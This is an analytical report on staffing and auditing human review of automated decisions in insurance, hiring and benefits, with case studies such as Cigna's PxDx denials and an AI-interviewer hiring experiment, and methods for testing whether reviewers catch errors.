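If half of all denials were appealed, the 341 reviewers would have to cut each review from an hour to about 17 minutes to keep up. The appeal rate could quite plausibly double, since 19.9 per cent of CVS Health's denials are already appealed and the rate across all insurers was only 7.5 per cent in 2019.

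A low appeal rate can hide a shortage of reviewers because nobody sees how the insurer would handle the cases that people do not bring. An insurer with 341 reviewers and one with 1,186 might both answer every appeal on time now. The shortage can also keep the rate low. If the phone line is always busy or earlier appeals took months, some people will give up before they file, and it will look as if the insurer needs no more staff.

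#### Why the overturn rate does not apply to everyone

The 80.7 per cent reversal rate on appeal may not hold for all 4.1 million denials, so we cannot conclude that insurers wrongly denied 3.3 million requests. As with Michigan's fraud findings, people with good cases may be more likely to appeal, and so may those with more serious illnesses or more persistent doctors. Insurers reversed about 380,000 denials on appeal, or 9.3 per cent of the total. If every patient had appealed, the share reversed could have been anywhere from 9.3 per cent, if none of the other patients had won, to 97.8 per cent, if all of them had. The published figures are not enough to narrow this range.

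The overturn rate would probably fall as more people appealed, even if reviewers applied the same standard. If people appealed half of all denials and 40 per cent of the additional appeals succeeded, the overall rate would drop from 80.7 to about 49 per cent. An insurer might present the lower rate as evidence that its first decisions had improved, although they had not changed.

Comparisons between insurers don't settle how strong this selection is. If only people with the strongest cases appealed, insurers with few appeals should overturn a larger share of the denials appealed. But Kaiser has both the lowest appeal rate, 1.6 per cent, and the lowest overturn rate, 51 per cent. Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals, so its figures are weak evidence about selection.

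An insurer may also reverse a decision that was right on the evidence available at the time. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a required document. If so, the reviewer might need only a few minutes to check the new paperwork, and the staffing figures above would be too high. An insurer could check this by timing its appeals and recording why each one succeeded.

The organisation could also have experienced reviewers reconsider a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share that reviewers would reverse to within about 5 percentage points. At an hour per case, the review would take one person about 12 weeks.

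## Assessing the human alternative in hiring

Offering human review only after a rejection does little to limit how many people can ask an employer for it, because a large employer may reject nine applicants in ten. Medicare Advantage insurers, by contrast, approve more than nine requests in ten. The hypothetical letting company cut the maximum number of review requests it could receive from 10,000 a month to 2,000 by offering an appeal instead of an opt-out. The same change would cut the maximum only to 9,000 for an employer with 10,000 applicants and 1,000 jobs.

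### From application to offer

PSG Global Solutions is a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes its hiring process in unusual detail, using 70,884 applications from March to June 2025.

| Step | What software does | What a person could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Scores online applicants on how much detail they gave, and drops those below a threshold | Read the application |
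| Scheduling | Assigns applicants to recruiters in rotation | Nothing, since this step rejects nobody |
| Interview | An AI voice agent asks the questions by phone | Interview the applicant for 10 to 20 minutes |
| Test | Runs a 30-minute test of English and reasoning | Set and mark an exercise |
| Decision | Nothing: a recruiter reviews the interview and test scores, then decides | – |

An online applicant who wanted no software used to assess them would need a person to read the application, another to conduct the interview and someone to mark an exercise.

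Elsewhere, software often does more of the rejecting. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite a 2021 survey of American, British and German executives. Over nine in ten of the organisations with recruitment management software used it to sort or reject applications. Of those asked, 88 per cent agreed that good candidates lose out because their CVs do not exactly match the job description. Some employers have also removed the interviewer. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, describe applicants submitting answers on an online platform, without talking to anyone, for algorithms to assess.

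Handing the initial filter back to people usually takes the most staff time, because every applicant passes through it. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 300 reach an interview, and 5 per cent opt out at each stage. Recruiters have 500 more applications to read but only 15 more interviews to conduct. At five minutes per application and half an hour per interview, that is about 42 hours of reading and less than 8 hours of interviewing.

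Employers need people at the end of the hiring process whether or not applicants decline AI processing. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) examined 40 works on AI recruitment and found none showing that software could safely make the final decision alone.

### Applications and recruiters

Good public figures for applications per vacancy or the number of working recruiters are hard to find. At the Philippine firm, recruiters interviewed about 18 applicants for every person who started work. The firm had 131 recruiters, but 43 of them handled 90 per cent of the applications, or about 107 each per week. An assessor who counted all 131 as experienced reserves would overestimate the firm's reserve.

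American employers had 7.7 million openings in October 2026 and made 5.4 million hires, according to figures Staney cites. Staney argues that recruiting teams are not growing to match, so recruiters have less time for each list of candidates. This is a practitioner's judgement, and the national figures do not show the number of recruiters.

AI-written applications make the shortage worse. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 which found that employers now valued customised applications less, and that a tailored cover letter had become a weaker predictor of being hired. A recruiter may therefore spend as long as before on an application and learn less from it. If the human alternative is someone reading the CV, it may no longer help a good applicant who writes badly very much.

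The paper proposes accepting the applicants who look strongest and offering some of the others an optional second route. This proposal is a mathematical model, not a trial. The second route would also need staff if people had to assess what applicants submitted.

### What happened when applicants could choose

The firm judged 67,056 of the applications eligible and randomly assigned 40,103 to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human interviewer, and 13,396 to a group whose applicants could choose between the two. Recruiters made every hiring decision, and the AI told applicants so at the start of the call. Applicants who chose a recruiter were therefore declining only an AI interviewer, not an automated decision.

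| Share of all applications in the group | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73 per cent | 8.70 per cent |
| Started the job | 6.62 per cent | 5.63 per cent |
| Still employed after a month | 5.42 per cent | 4.62 per cent |

In relative terms, the AI group received 12 per cent more offers, and 17 per cent more of its members were still employed a month after starting. The differences are too large to be due to chance. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that the people hired were no less productive. The firm supplied the data, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended, but random assignment makes the main result hard to dismiss.

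Among applicants who made a choice, 78 per cent picked the AI. The share was 82 per cent for people who applied online and 69 per cent for those who came to a recruitment office. Convenience probably explains part of this, because the AI could interview someone as soon as they received the invitation. The way the firm asked may also have mattered, since a recruiter asked applicants at the offices, while the AI phoned online applicants who did not respond, explained how it worked and asked them to choose.

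The experiment also found that more applicants refused the AI when they had an easy choice. Among applicants assigned to the AI without a choice, about 5 per cent of interviews ended because the person would not talk to a machine. When the firm offered a recruiter instead, 22 per cent accepted. An employer that estimates demand by counting people who hang up could plan for less than a quarter of the requests that a clear offer would bring.

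#### What 22 per cent means for recruiters

The firm received about 5,100 eligible applications a week. If it used AI for everyone except those who asked for a person, recruiters would have about 1,100 interviews a week. At 15 minutes each, that is full-time work for eight people, compared with about 36 if recruiters interviewed everyone.

Suppose the firm kept only those eight interviewers, and a news story about the AI then led half of all applicants to ask for a person. The team would receive 2,550 requests a week and could handle 1,120. After one week, a new applicant would wait nine days for an interview, although the firm normally attempts one within about half a day. Recruiters who review AI interviews could help, but then the reviews would fall behind.

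A long legal deadline is less useful in hiring than in benefits work. Successful online applicants at this firm typically started work about three weeks after applying. If a rejected applicant in such a process waited Colorado's full 45 days for a review, the person hired instead could by then have been in the job for three weeks. The employer could still consider the applicant for the next opening, but a firm with only one vacancy could offer little.

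#### Whether people who decline the AI wait longer or do worse

Among online applicants who were eventually hired, those assigned to a recruiter did not wait longer overall. The median time from application to interview was 0.51 days with a recruiter and 0.32 with the AI, but the median time from interview to offer was 2.58 days with a recruiter and 6.69 with the AI. AI interviews had to wait for a recruiter to review them, while recruiters who had done the interview themselves could probably decide sooner. This comparison covers only people who got jobs, at a firm that still had plenty of interviewers.

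A human interview reduced an applicant's chance of an offer by about one percentage point. Among applicants who could choose, 9.2 per cent received offers, a rate between those of the other two groups, so offering the choice did no obvious harm.

Applicants who refused the AI when they had no alternative may have done much worse. They had to complete an interview before taking the test, so refusing would have ended their application unless a recruiter called back.

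An ordinary employer could easily miss a penalty for declining AI processing. Applicants who chose a recruiter had higher test scores than those who chose the AI (3.37 against 3.14 out of 6 in English, and 49.8 against 47.5 out of 100 in reasoning). If stronger applicants choose the human route but get offers only at the average rate, the route may be holding them back. To check for this, the employer should compare applicants with similar scores, or offer the choice to a random half of applicants. The employer also benefits from keeping the human route quick, since the people waiting in it may be slightly better candidates.

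### Whether the result applies to other jobs

These were short, structured interviews for entry-level jobs that mostly involve talking on the phone. Jabarian, quoted in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, cautions that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. An applicant for a senior post may want to question a future manager, and a scripted AI is a poor substitute. The applicants were also fairly optimistic about AI, with 47 per cent of those surveyed expecting it to affect them positively at work and 19 per cent negatively.

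Americans seem warier. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which about two-thirds of respondents would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. In their own experiment, 1,919 American job seekers repeatedly chose between two hypothetical hiring systems with randomly varied features. They were 13 percentage points more likely to choose a system if they could request a human evaluation from the start. The increase was 16 points for human review after a rejection and 29 points for having a person decide after the AI made suggestions.

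These results fit the Philippine ones better than they seem to. People may not mind a machine asking the questions as long as a person makes the decision, as one always did at the Philippine firm. An employer that let AI decide as well should expect more than 22 per cent to want a person.

Wang and colleagues also found that people valued the human option about as much when a system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants as when it rejected 30 per cent. If that holds outside a survey, more accurate software will not eliminate the demand for human recruiters. But the experiment did not measure how many of the people who want the option would use it.

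Cost could make the human alternative scarcer in richer countries. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 in a low-wage market and $6.37 in a high-wage one, compared with $1.30 to $3.03 for an AI interview. Employers in high-wage countries would save more by cutting interviewers, so they have more reason to employ too few to cope if many applicants decline AI interviews.

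### New York City: a right to ask

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools and a notice to candidates at least 10 business days before an employer uses one. The notice must "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or accommodation". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to "opt out".

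The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) states that nothing in the city's rules on automated hiring tools "requires an employer or employment agency to provide an alternative selection process". The employer must explain how to request one only "if available". A disabled applicant may be entitled to an accommodation under other laws, but the employer can refuse anyone else's request.

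Many applicants may never see the notice. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), lets employers put a general notice on the jobs section of their website instead of in each advertisement. In *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found bias audits from 18 and notices from 13. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers judge for themselves whether it covers their tools. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight can decide that the law does not apply.

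In a December 2025 audit, the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department found one problem in 32 companies' audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence of how many applicants want a human alternative.

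The department has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more staff and money and is taking a more aggressive approach generally. Stricter enforcement should produce more notices, and so more requests. But employers could still refuse those requests, and California may exempt their hiring tools. Of these three American laws, then, only Colorado's is likely to require many employers to keep reviewers for rejected applicants.

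### Colorado: when a recruiter has seen the score

Colorado's duty of human review depends on whether the software materially influenced the decision. Under the rules adopted in November 2026, the state presumes that it did if the software produced a rank, score, classification or recommendation about someone and the employer looked at that output before or while deciding.

Staney describes the rules' own hiring example. A manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score. The manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, but could not do so after simply hiring the top person on a ranked list. Evidence that helps to rebut the presumption includes showing that the person who decided:

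- independently analysed substantial information other than the AI's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct their own review
- had expertise in the subject.

It also helps if the employer has made a decision that went against the AI's output.

An employer with this evidence may owe no further human review, because its staff made the decision themselves. An assessor can use the same records to check whether recruiters have the time and authority to decide without the AI.

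A surge in applications can make it harder for an employer to show that its recruiters made independent decisions. A recruiter with 35 hours has about five minutes for each of 400 applications, but less than three for each of 800. As independence becomes harder to show, more rejected applicants become entitled to a review, which the same recruiters may have to do. If an employer rejected 4,600 people a week, roughly the number who left the Philippine firm's process without an offer, and 5 per cent asked for reviews taking half an hour each, it would need more than three full-time reviewers.

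Hiding the score from the recruiter might not avoid the duty. The Colorado General Assembly's definition of material influence includes "constraining" a decision, which could cover a filter that removes an applicant before the recruiter sees the list.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, which sells hiring systems to large employers, and got none of them. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* (2025), his lawsuit alleges that Workday's recommendation system discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this.

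In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people must opt into. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its tools during the relevant period, and that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. The judge did not accept size as a reason to withhold notice, writing that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Colorado's August draft, by contrast, listed an employer's capacity among the factors that might excuse it from reviewing decisions.

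The ruling does not mean that Workday discriminated. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the bar for preliminary certification is low, and that employers usually ask the court to break up the collective after both sides have gathered evidence. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Wiggins Childs (2026) announced that applicants aged 40 and over had until 7 March 2026 to join. *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (Maynard Nexsen, 2026) reported that the case was pending in April, and *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated it as active on 1 October.

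A person who joins the lawsuit seeks a remedy for past rejections. Joining does not opt them out of AI, so Workday's software can still score their next application. It also does not make any employer reconsider them.

Even so, both can require someone to look at individual cases. A plan filed with the court in August 2025 would have the parties ask Workday's customers what the software had recommended about each person who joined the lawsuit. If 10,000 people joined and each had applied to 20 employers, those employers would have 200,000 applications to trace. A ruling against Workday could also prompt current applicants to request human review from many of its customers in the same week, and those customers, not Workday, would have to find the reviewers.

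Another case could create a more direct route to review. Mills reports that *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* is testing whether AI scores for job applicants count as consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That law generally gives a reporting company 30 days to reinvestigate information a person disputes. If the plaintiffs win, vendors too may need staff to handle disputes.

### Whether human recruiters are any better

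Recruiters were hasty and biased long before they had AI, and the Philippine experiment offers some support for preferring the AI interviewer. In a survey after the interviews, 6.0 per cent of people interviewed by a recruiter said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 3.3 per cent of those interviewed by the AI. The exact figures are uncertain because few people reported discrimination and only 14 per cent of those invited completed the survey. Recruiters also covered a median of five topics per interview, compared with nine for the AI, although both had the same guide. Haste is one possible reason, but recruiters also ended interviews early more often than the AI did when an applicant did not meet the requirements.

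An applicant who asks for a person may get a shorter interview and a slightly lower chance of a job. This is a good reason not to assume that human review is fairer. It is a weaker reason to withdraw human review, because the experiment compared ways of interviewing. Recruiters made every hiring decision, so the experiment provides no evidence that software should reject people by itself.

If many employers use the same flawed screening software, it may also reject an applicant everywhere for the same reason, just as software repeated one mistake across claimants in the benefits cases. Mobley alleges this harm. A human alternative can limit it only if the recruiter does not start from the software's score.

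An employer can improve its human interviews at little expense by recording which topics its recruiters cover and giving them time to finish the list. If it knows that applicants who choose a human interviewer currently get a worse interview, it should tell applicants before they choose.

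## Checking that human review stays real when the queue grows

An organisation can have staff answer every request on time and still provide almost no real review if they only confirm the software's decisions. It cannot detect this by counting reviewers or checking the backlog, which may stay at zero.

In the invented benefits agency's four-week wave, reviewers had 7 minutes for each of the 3,000 weekly requests, but a proper review takes 52.5 minutes. If a reviewer needs one minute to glance at a file and confirm the decision, the team could answer all 3,000 requests by properly reviewing about 350 and confirming the other 2,650 after a glance. The agency would report that every claimant had received human review within the week, and its coverage ratio would seem to have risen from 2 per cent to 15 per cent.

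### Why a long queue favours the software's answer

Agreeing with the software is usually less work than disagreeing with it. A reviewer who reverses a decision may have to recalculate a payment, write reasons and persuade a supervisor. Green (2022) reports in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, need a written justification and a supervisor's approval to override the county's risk tool. Such a rule may prevent careless overrides, but it also gives a reviewer with a long queue a reason to avoid overriding the tool. Requiring equally specific reasons for confirming a decision would remove some of the difference in work.

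Reviewers may also fear blame. The EDPS notes that they may hesitate to override a system in case it later turns out to have been right.

Targets add to the pressure when managers judge staff by the number of cases they close, because a glance then counts as much as a full review. The backlog divided by weekly completions gives early warning of long waits, but it also improves when reviewers stop reading the files.

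In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang describe something similar in companies that use generative AI. Members of an industry panel told them that people who check AI-written documents sometimes "let it go" because too much arrives too fast. Tate and Yang add that when overloaded experts resign, their replacements may be junior staff who trust the AI more and sign off faster. This is commentary on a panel discussion about business documents, so it cannot show how often the same thing happens when people review decisions about individuals. But it suggests that review could get worse even if the number of reviewers stays the same.

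### How people respond to an AI's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It can lead someone to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert, or to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. A reviewer reconsidering a rejection mainly risks following wrong advice.

Experience does not prevent reviewers from relying too much on AI. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, however experienced they were. Green cites research in which London police officers checking live facial recognition matches judged them to be correct at three times the true rate.

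People can also make the opposite mistake. American judges often override a risk score that supports releasing a defendant before trial, which has led to more detention.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured how much work people do when an AI seems sure of its answer. They recruited 1,501 Americans online and asked them to judge whether each of 30 factual statements was true. Participants saw the AI's estimate of how likely a statement was to be true, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers adjusted its estimates so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the statements it rated 70 per cent likely were in fact true.

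People spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave even odds. In a second stage with new participants, showing the AI's estimate rather than hiding it reduced the average time from 48.3 seconds to 44.6, and the share of statements for which people used an outside source from 69 to 63 per cent. Accuracy still rose from 68.9 to 72.3 per cent, because the benefit of seeing the estimate outweighed the harm from reduced effort.

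These participants trusted their own information too much when the AI was confident, and would have scored higher by copying it. When it gave even odds, they were right 62 per cent of the time, so they added something the AI lacked. The most accurate arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and left the rest to people. It got 74.9 per cent right, and hiding the AI's estimates from those people made almost no difference.

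That result is a reasonable argument for automating routine decisions, but it applies less well to human review on request. Suppose 5 per cent of a system's confident rejections are wrong, and wrongly rejected people are four times as likely to ask for review as correctly rejected people. About 17 per cent of the rejections that reach a reviewer will then be wrong. The AI's confidence is a worse guide to these cases than to the whole caseload, but it may still lead a reviewer to put less effort into them.

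The participants were untrained, had no queue, and learned the right answer after each statement. Nobody's income depended on their answers. Professional reviewers might be more careful, or a long queue might reduce their effort further. The size of the effect also varies. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI advice cut effort by nearly 40 per cent.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

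Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green's argument against them runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Most evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check it. Judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one. Explanations can increase trust in wrong answers, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.
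3. The policies therefore give the public false reassurance. They make flawed systems easier to adopt and let managers and vendors blame front-line staff for the results.
4. So an agency should have to show in advance, with evidence, that an algorithm suits the decision and that any human oversight of it works. It should also need public approval.

One example for the third step comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

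The second step is too strong for many requests for human review. Much of the evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A benefits reviewer often has firmer evidence, like a payslip showing that the income figure is wrong. If the software never received the payslip, the reviewer doesn't need to predict better than it does. Green's own sources also include contrary evidence, including an evaluation in which Allegheny County staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study did better than the AI when its predictions were uncertain.

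The third step rests mainly on examples, which show that officials sometimes use human oversight as an excuse but not how often. Even a weak review may be the only remedy a rejected person has. Green proposes only that governments stop treating human oversight as enough, not that they abandon it.

The argument is most convincing where reviewers start from the software's answer. Someone who opts out beforehand gets a decision from a person who has no AI result to follow, so automation bias cannot affect it. A Californian business that offers an appeal instead of an opt-out will have fewer cases, but its reviewers will have the harder task of judging the software's decision. Green considers it a promising partial remedy to have reviewers record their own preliminary decision before they see the AI's. This takes longer than glancing over the AI's decision, so a busy office will be tempted to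 drop it.

### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A system called PxDx flagged claims in which the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. Each month the doctors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

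Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. Even at five minutes per claim, reviewing 300,000 claims would take 25,000 hours, which would occupy about 78 doctors working 40 hours a week for eight weeks.

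Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal, which would still mean 15,000 appeals. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 1,250 hours, more than twelve times as long as the doctors had spent on all the denials.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, seven months after he had taken it. The second doctor's letter gave a reason specific to his case, so specific reasons do not prove that a reviewer has considered whether the decision makes sense.

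Cigna Healthcare (2023) replied that PxDx is simple code-matching software, not AI, and that it applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures after the patient has received them. It said the system automatically pays the vast majority of the claims it checks, and that its denials make up less than 1 per cent of all Cigna's claims. These points are relevant to how much harm the system did, but they do not address the 1.2-second figure. In a later court filing, Cigna (2025) denied the allegation that includes that figure. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little here, because a doctor can just as easily approve a matching rule's output without reading the file.

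Patients sued in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of the case to continue. The judge assumed that the patients' allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. The judge also found that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs.

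The ruling did not establish how long the doctors spent. By August 2026, two plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed a 29 October deadline for the brief asking the court to treat the case as a class action.

### Uber: review that the company could not prove

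Uber told a Dutch court that people had reviewed its decisions to dismiss drivers, but it could not show that their review made any difference. It said its Risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand after software flagged possible fraud. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found no evidence that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after the first warning and then based its decision on the conversation.

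The court therefore treated the dismissals as solely automated, overturning the lower court on this point, according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023). According to Personnel Today, Uber said that very specific circumstances had triggered the warnings and that human teams had reviewed the decisions. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties in two drivers' cases (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing*, 2023).

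Uber failed because it could not show that human review might have changed the result, so the court did not have to find that nobody had looked at the cases. An organisation that records only a reviewer's name and the date would have the same difficulty. It should also record which evidence the reviewer opened, whether they contacted the person affected, and what they would have decided without the software's answer.

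### Tests of review quality

Time logs are the easiest place for an auditor to start, because they can prove that a review did not happen. Nobody reads a 30-page file in a minute. But a long time proves very little, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. Averages can also mislead. The agency's 350 full reviews and 2,650 glances average 7 minutes, although no case took 7 minutes. The auditor should therefore look at the full spread of times and check for batches signed within seconds of one another. Some short reviews are adequate, for example when a claimant has only corrected a typing error.

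The share of decisions that reviewers change is equally easy to collect but harder to interpret. Green notes that European and British regulators have warned organisations to treat decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. However, a high rate of changes doesn't prove that the review is good, because people often override the algorithm in the wrong cases. If managers set a target for changes, staff will meet it whether or not the changes are justified. A sudden drop in the rate during a surge is worth investigating, though the cause could be either hurried reviewers or weaker cases.

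A blind check provides better evidence. The auditor gives a random sample of finished cases to experienced reviewers who see the original evidence but neither the software's answer nor the first reviewer's. If the first reviewers often disagree with the blind reviewers, and their answers nearly always match the software's when they do, the software is probably influencing the first reviewers.

Blinding is difficult when only rejected people can ask for review, because reviewers know that the software rejected every application they see. Mixing in some approved applications helps. Careful people also disagree about borderline cases, so the auditor should have two blind reviewers decide some of the same files and measure how often they differ. The check cannot detect a bad rule that everyone follows, such as Robodebt's income averaging.

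The most direct way to measure whether reviewers catch mistakes is for the auditor to add cases with known wrong decisions to the ordinary queue, without telling reviewers which they are. Altered copies of closed cases are best, because then no real claimant waits longer or loses money. The auditor should also add some cases with correct decisions, because otherwise a reviewer who reversed everything would pass. The result applies only to the kinds of error in the test, and if those errors are obvious, reviewers will look better than they are.

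### Two offices with a 2 per cent reversal rate

Suppose two offices each review 1,000 rejections and reverse 20 of them, all correctly. In office A, the software made 22 mistakes, so reviewers caught nearly all of them. In office B, it made 200, and reviewers caught only the 20 obvious ones.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rejections reversed | 20 | 20 |
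| Reversal rate | 2 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Wrong rejections before review | 22 | 200 |
| Wrong rejections after review | 2 | 180 |
| Errors expected in a blind check of 100 confirmed rejections | Fewer than 1 | 18 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | About 45 | About 5 |

The offices' ordinary records contain only the first three rows, which are the same for both offices. A blind check of 100 confirmed rejections from each office would easily distinguish them. Even if blind reviewers disagreed with 5 per cent of the correct decisions, they would differ from office A on about 5 cases and from office B on about 22. The auditor should also check the 20 reversals, because another office could reach a 2 per cent reversal rate by reversing 20 correct decisions.

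If the software makes very few mistakes, a blind check would not catch reviewers who confirm everything unread, but the planted-error test would. Catching them matters because software that is accurate now may later develop a fault, and they would not notice it.

An office that resembles A in an ordinary week may resemble B during a surge, so a test in a quiet month is not enough. If the agency blind-checked 25 cases a week at 52.5 minutes each, the work would take about 22 hours a week, or 6 per cent of its reviewers' spare time. Managers will want to use those hours on the queue when it is longest, but over a four-week surge the checks would cover 100 cases, enough to tell whether the agency had come to resemble B.

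## Testing the fallback before it is needed

Blind checks during a surge reveal weak reviews only after some claimants have received them. An organisation can find out sooner by staging the surge itself, in seven steps:

1. Choose which decisions the test covers.
2. Set a normal and a severe rate of requests.
3. Set the pass mark: a deadline, a level of accuracy, and the share of planted errors that reviewers must reverse.
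4. Run the test on paper.
5. Run it live on a sample of cases, with the AI's result hidden.
6. Record everything that broke.
7. Fix it and repeat the test.

### Choosing the decisions and the scenario

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2022), which sets out what the regulator expects of British banks and insurers, starts from a short list of important services that people outside the firm use. A deployer could start by testing the decisions where a long wait does the most harm. The test should cover every step from the request to the payment, including any that a contractor performs.

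Bank stress tests show how to set a severe scenario. The Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026) uses a hypothetical recession in which US unemployment rises to 10 per cent, house prices fall by 30 per cent and share prices fall by 58 per cent. The Federal Reserve runs each bank's data through its own models to calculate what would happen to the bank's capital ratio, which is roughly the shareholders' money available to absorb losses divided by the bank's risk-weighted assets. In this scenario, the combined ratio of the 32 banks fell from 12.8 per cent to a low of 11.2 per cent, and every bank met the 4.5 per cent minimum.

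Regulators set the scenario and the pass mark for banks. A regulator could similarly tell every benefits agency to assume that 15 per cent of people refuse for four weeks, which would make the agencies' results comparable. Until then, a deployer has to use its own estimate of the severe refusal rate, and someone outside the unit should approve that estimate before the test begins.

### Setting the pass mark

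The Prudential Regulation Authority requires firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the most disruption they could tolerate. The tolerance must include a length of time, and a firm can add a measure of volume, such as not operating below a certain percentage of normal capacity for more than a day. The limit also applies at peak times. Firms set it assuming that a disruption will happen, however unlikely.

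The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to set target recovery times for their functions and test their continuity plans at least once a year. It focuses on information technology, while the British rules also include people among the resources a service needs.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's limit depends mainly on risks to the firm, its policyholders and the financial system. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British firms treat their customers, also considers when disruption would cause clients "intolerable harm", according to Forvis Mazars' *Operational resilience*. The Financial Conduct Authority's test is a better model for human review, because a deployer can withstand a long queue more easily than a claimant with no money. A 45-day wait may be legal but still cause intolerable harm. If the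 invented benefits agency limited waits to 14 days, it would need 90 reviewers for the four-week wave instead of 69.

A deadline alone would reward hurried reviews, so the test should also measure accuracy. Reviewers should be about as accurate as staff were before automation, and they should reverse most of the planted errors, perhaps 40 out of 50. The deployer should write down all three targets before the test, because managers who have seen the results will be tempted to choose targets they have already met.

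### Running the test on paper, then live

The paper stage compares the expected number of requests with the time that named reviewers have available, based on the minutes each case takes. It should also follow individual cases. *Simulating the overload of medical processes due to system failures* describes a computer model that does this for a hospital. The researchers first time simulated patients going through treatment one at a time, with every resource free, then compare those times with the times when the imaging system fails. An agency could use the same method to find out whether cases would pile up waiting for the few officials authorised to sign decisions.

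It is also worth raising the refusal rate until the plan fails. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to test scenarios in which they would exceed their tolerance, so that managers know where the limit is.

In the live stage, reviewers decide cases without the AI's result, as they would for people who opt out beforehand. Reviews after a rejection need a separate exercise, because the reviewer normally knows what the AI decided. In that exercise, the assessor leaves the result visible and plants some errors. Reviewers should work for a full week from a queue they cannot finish, since a leisurely test on 20 files would not show how they behave under pressure.

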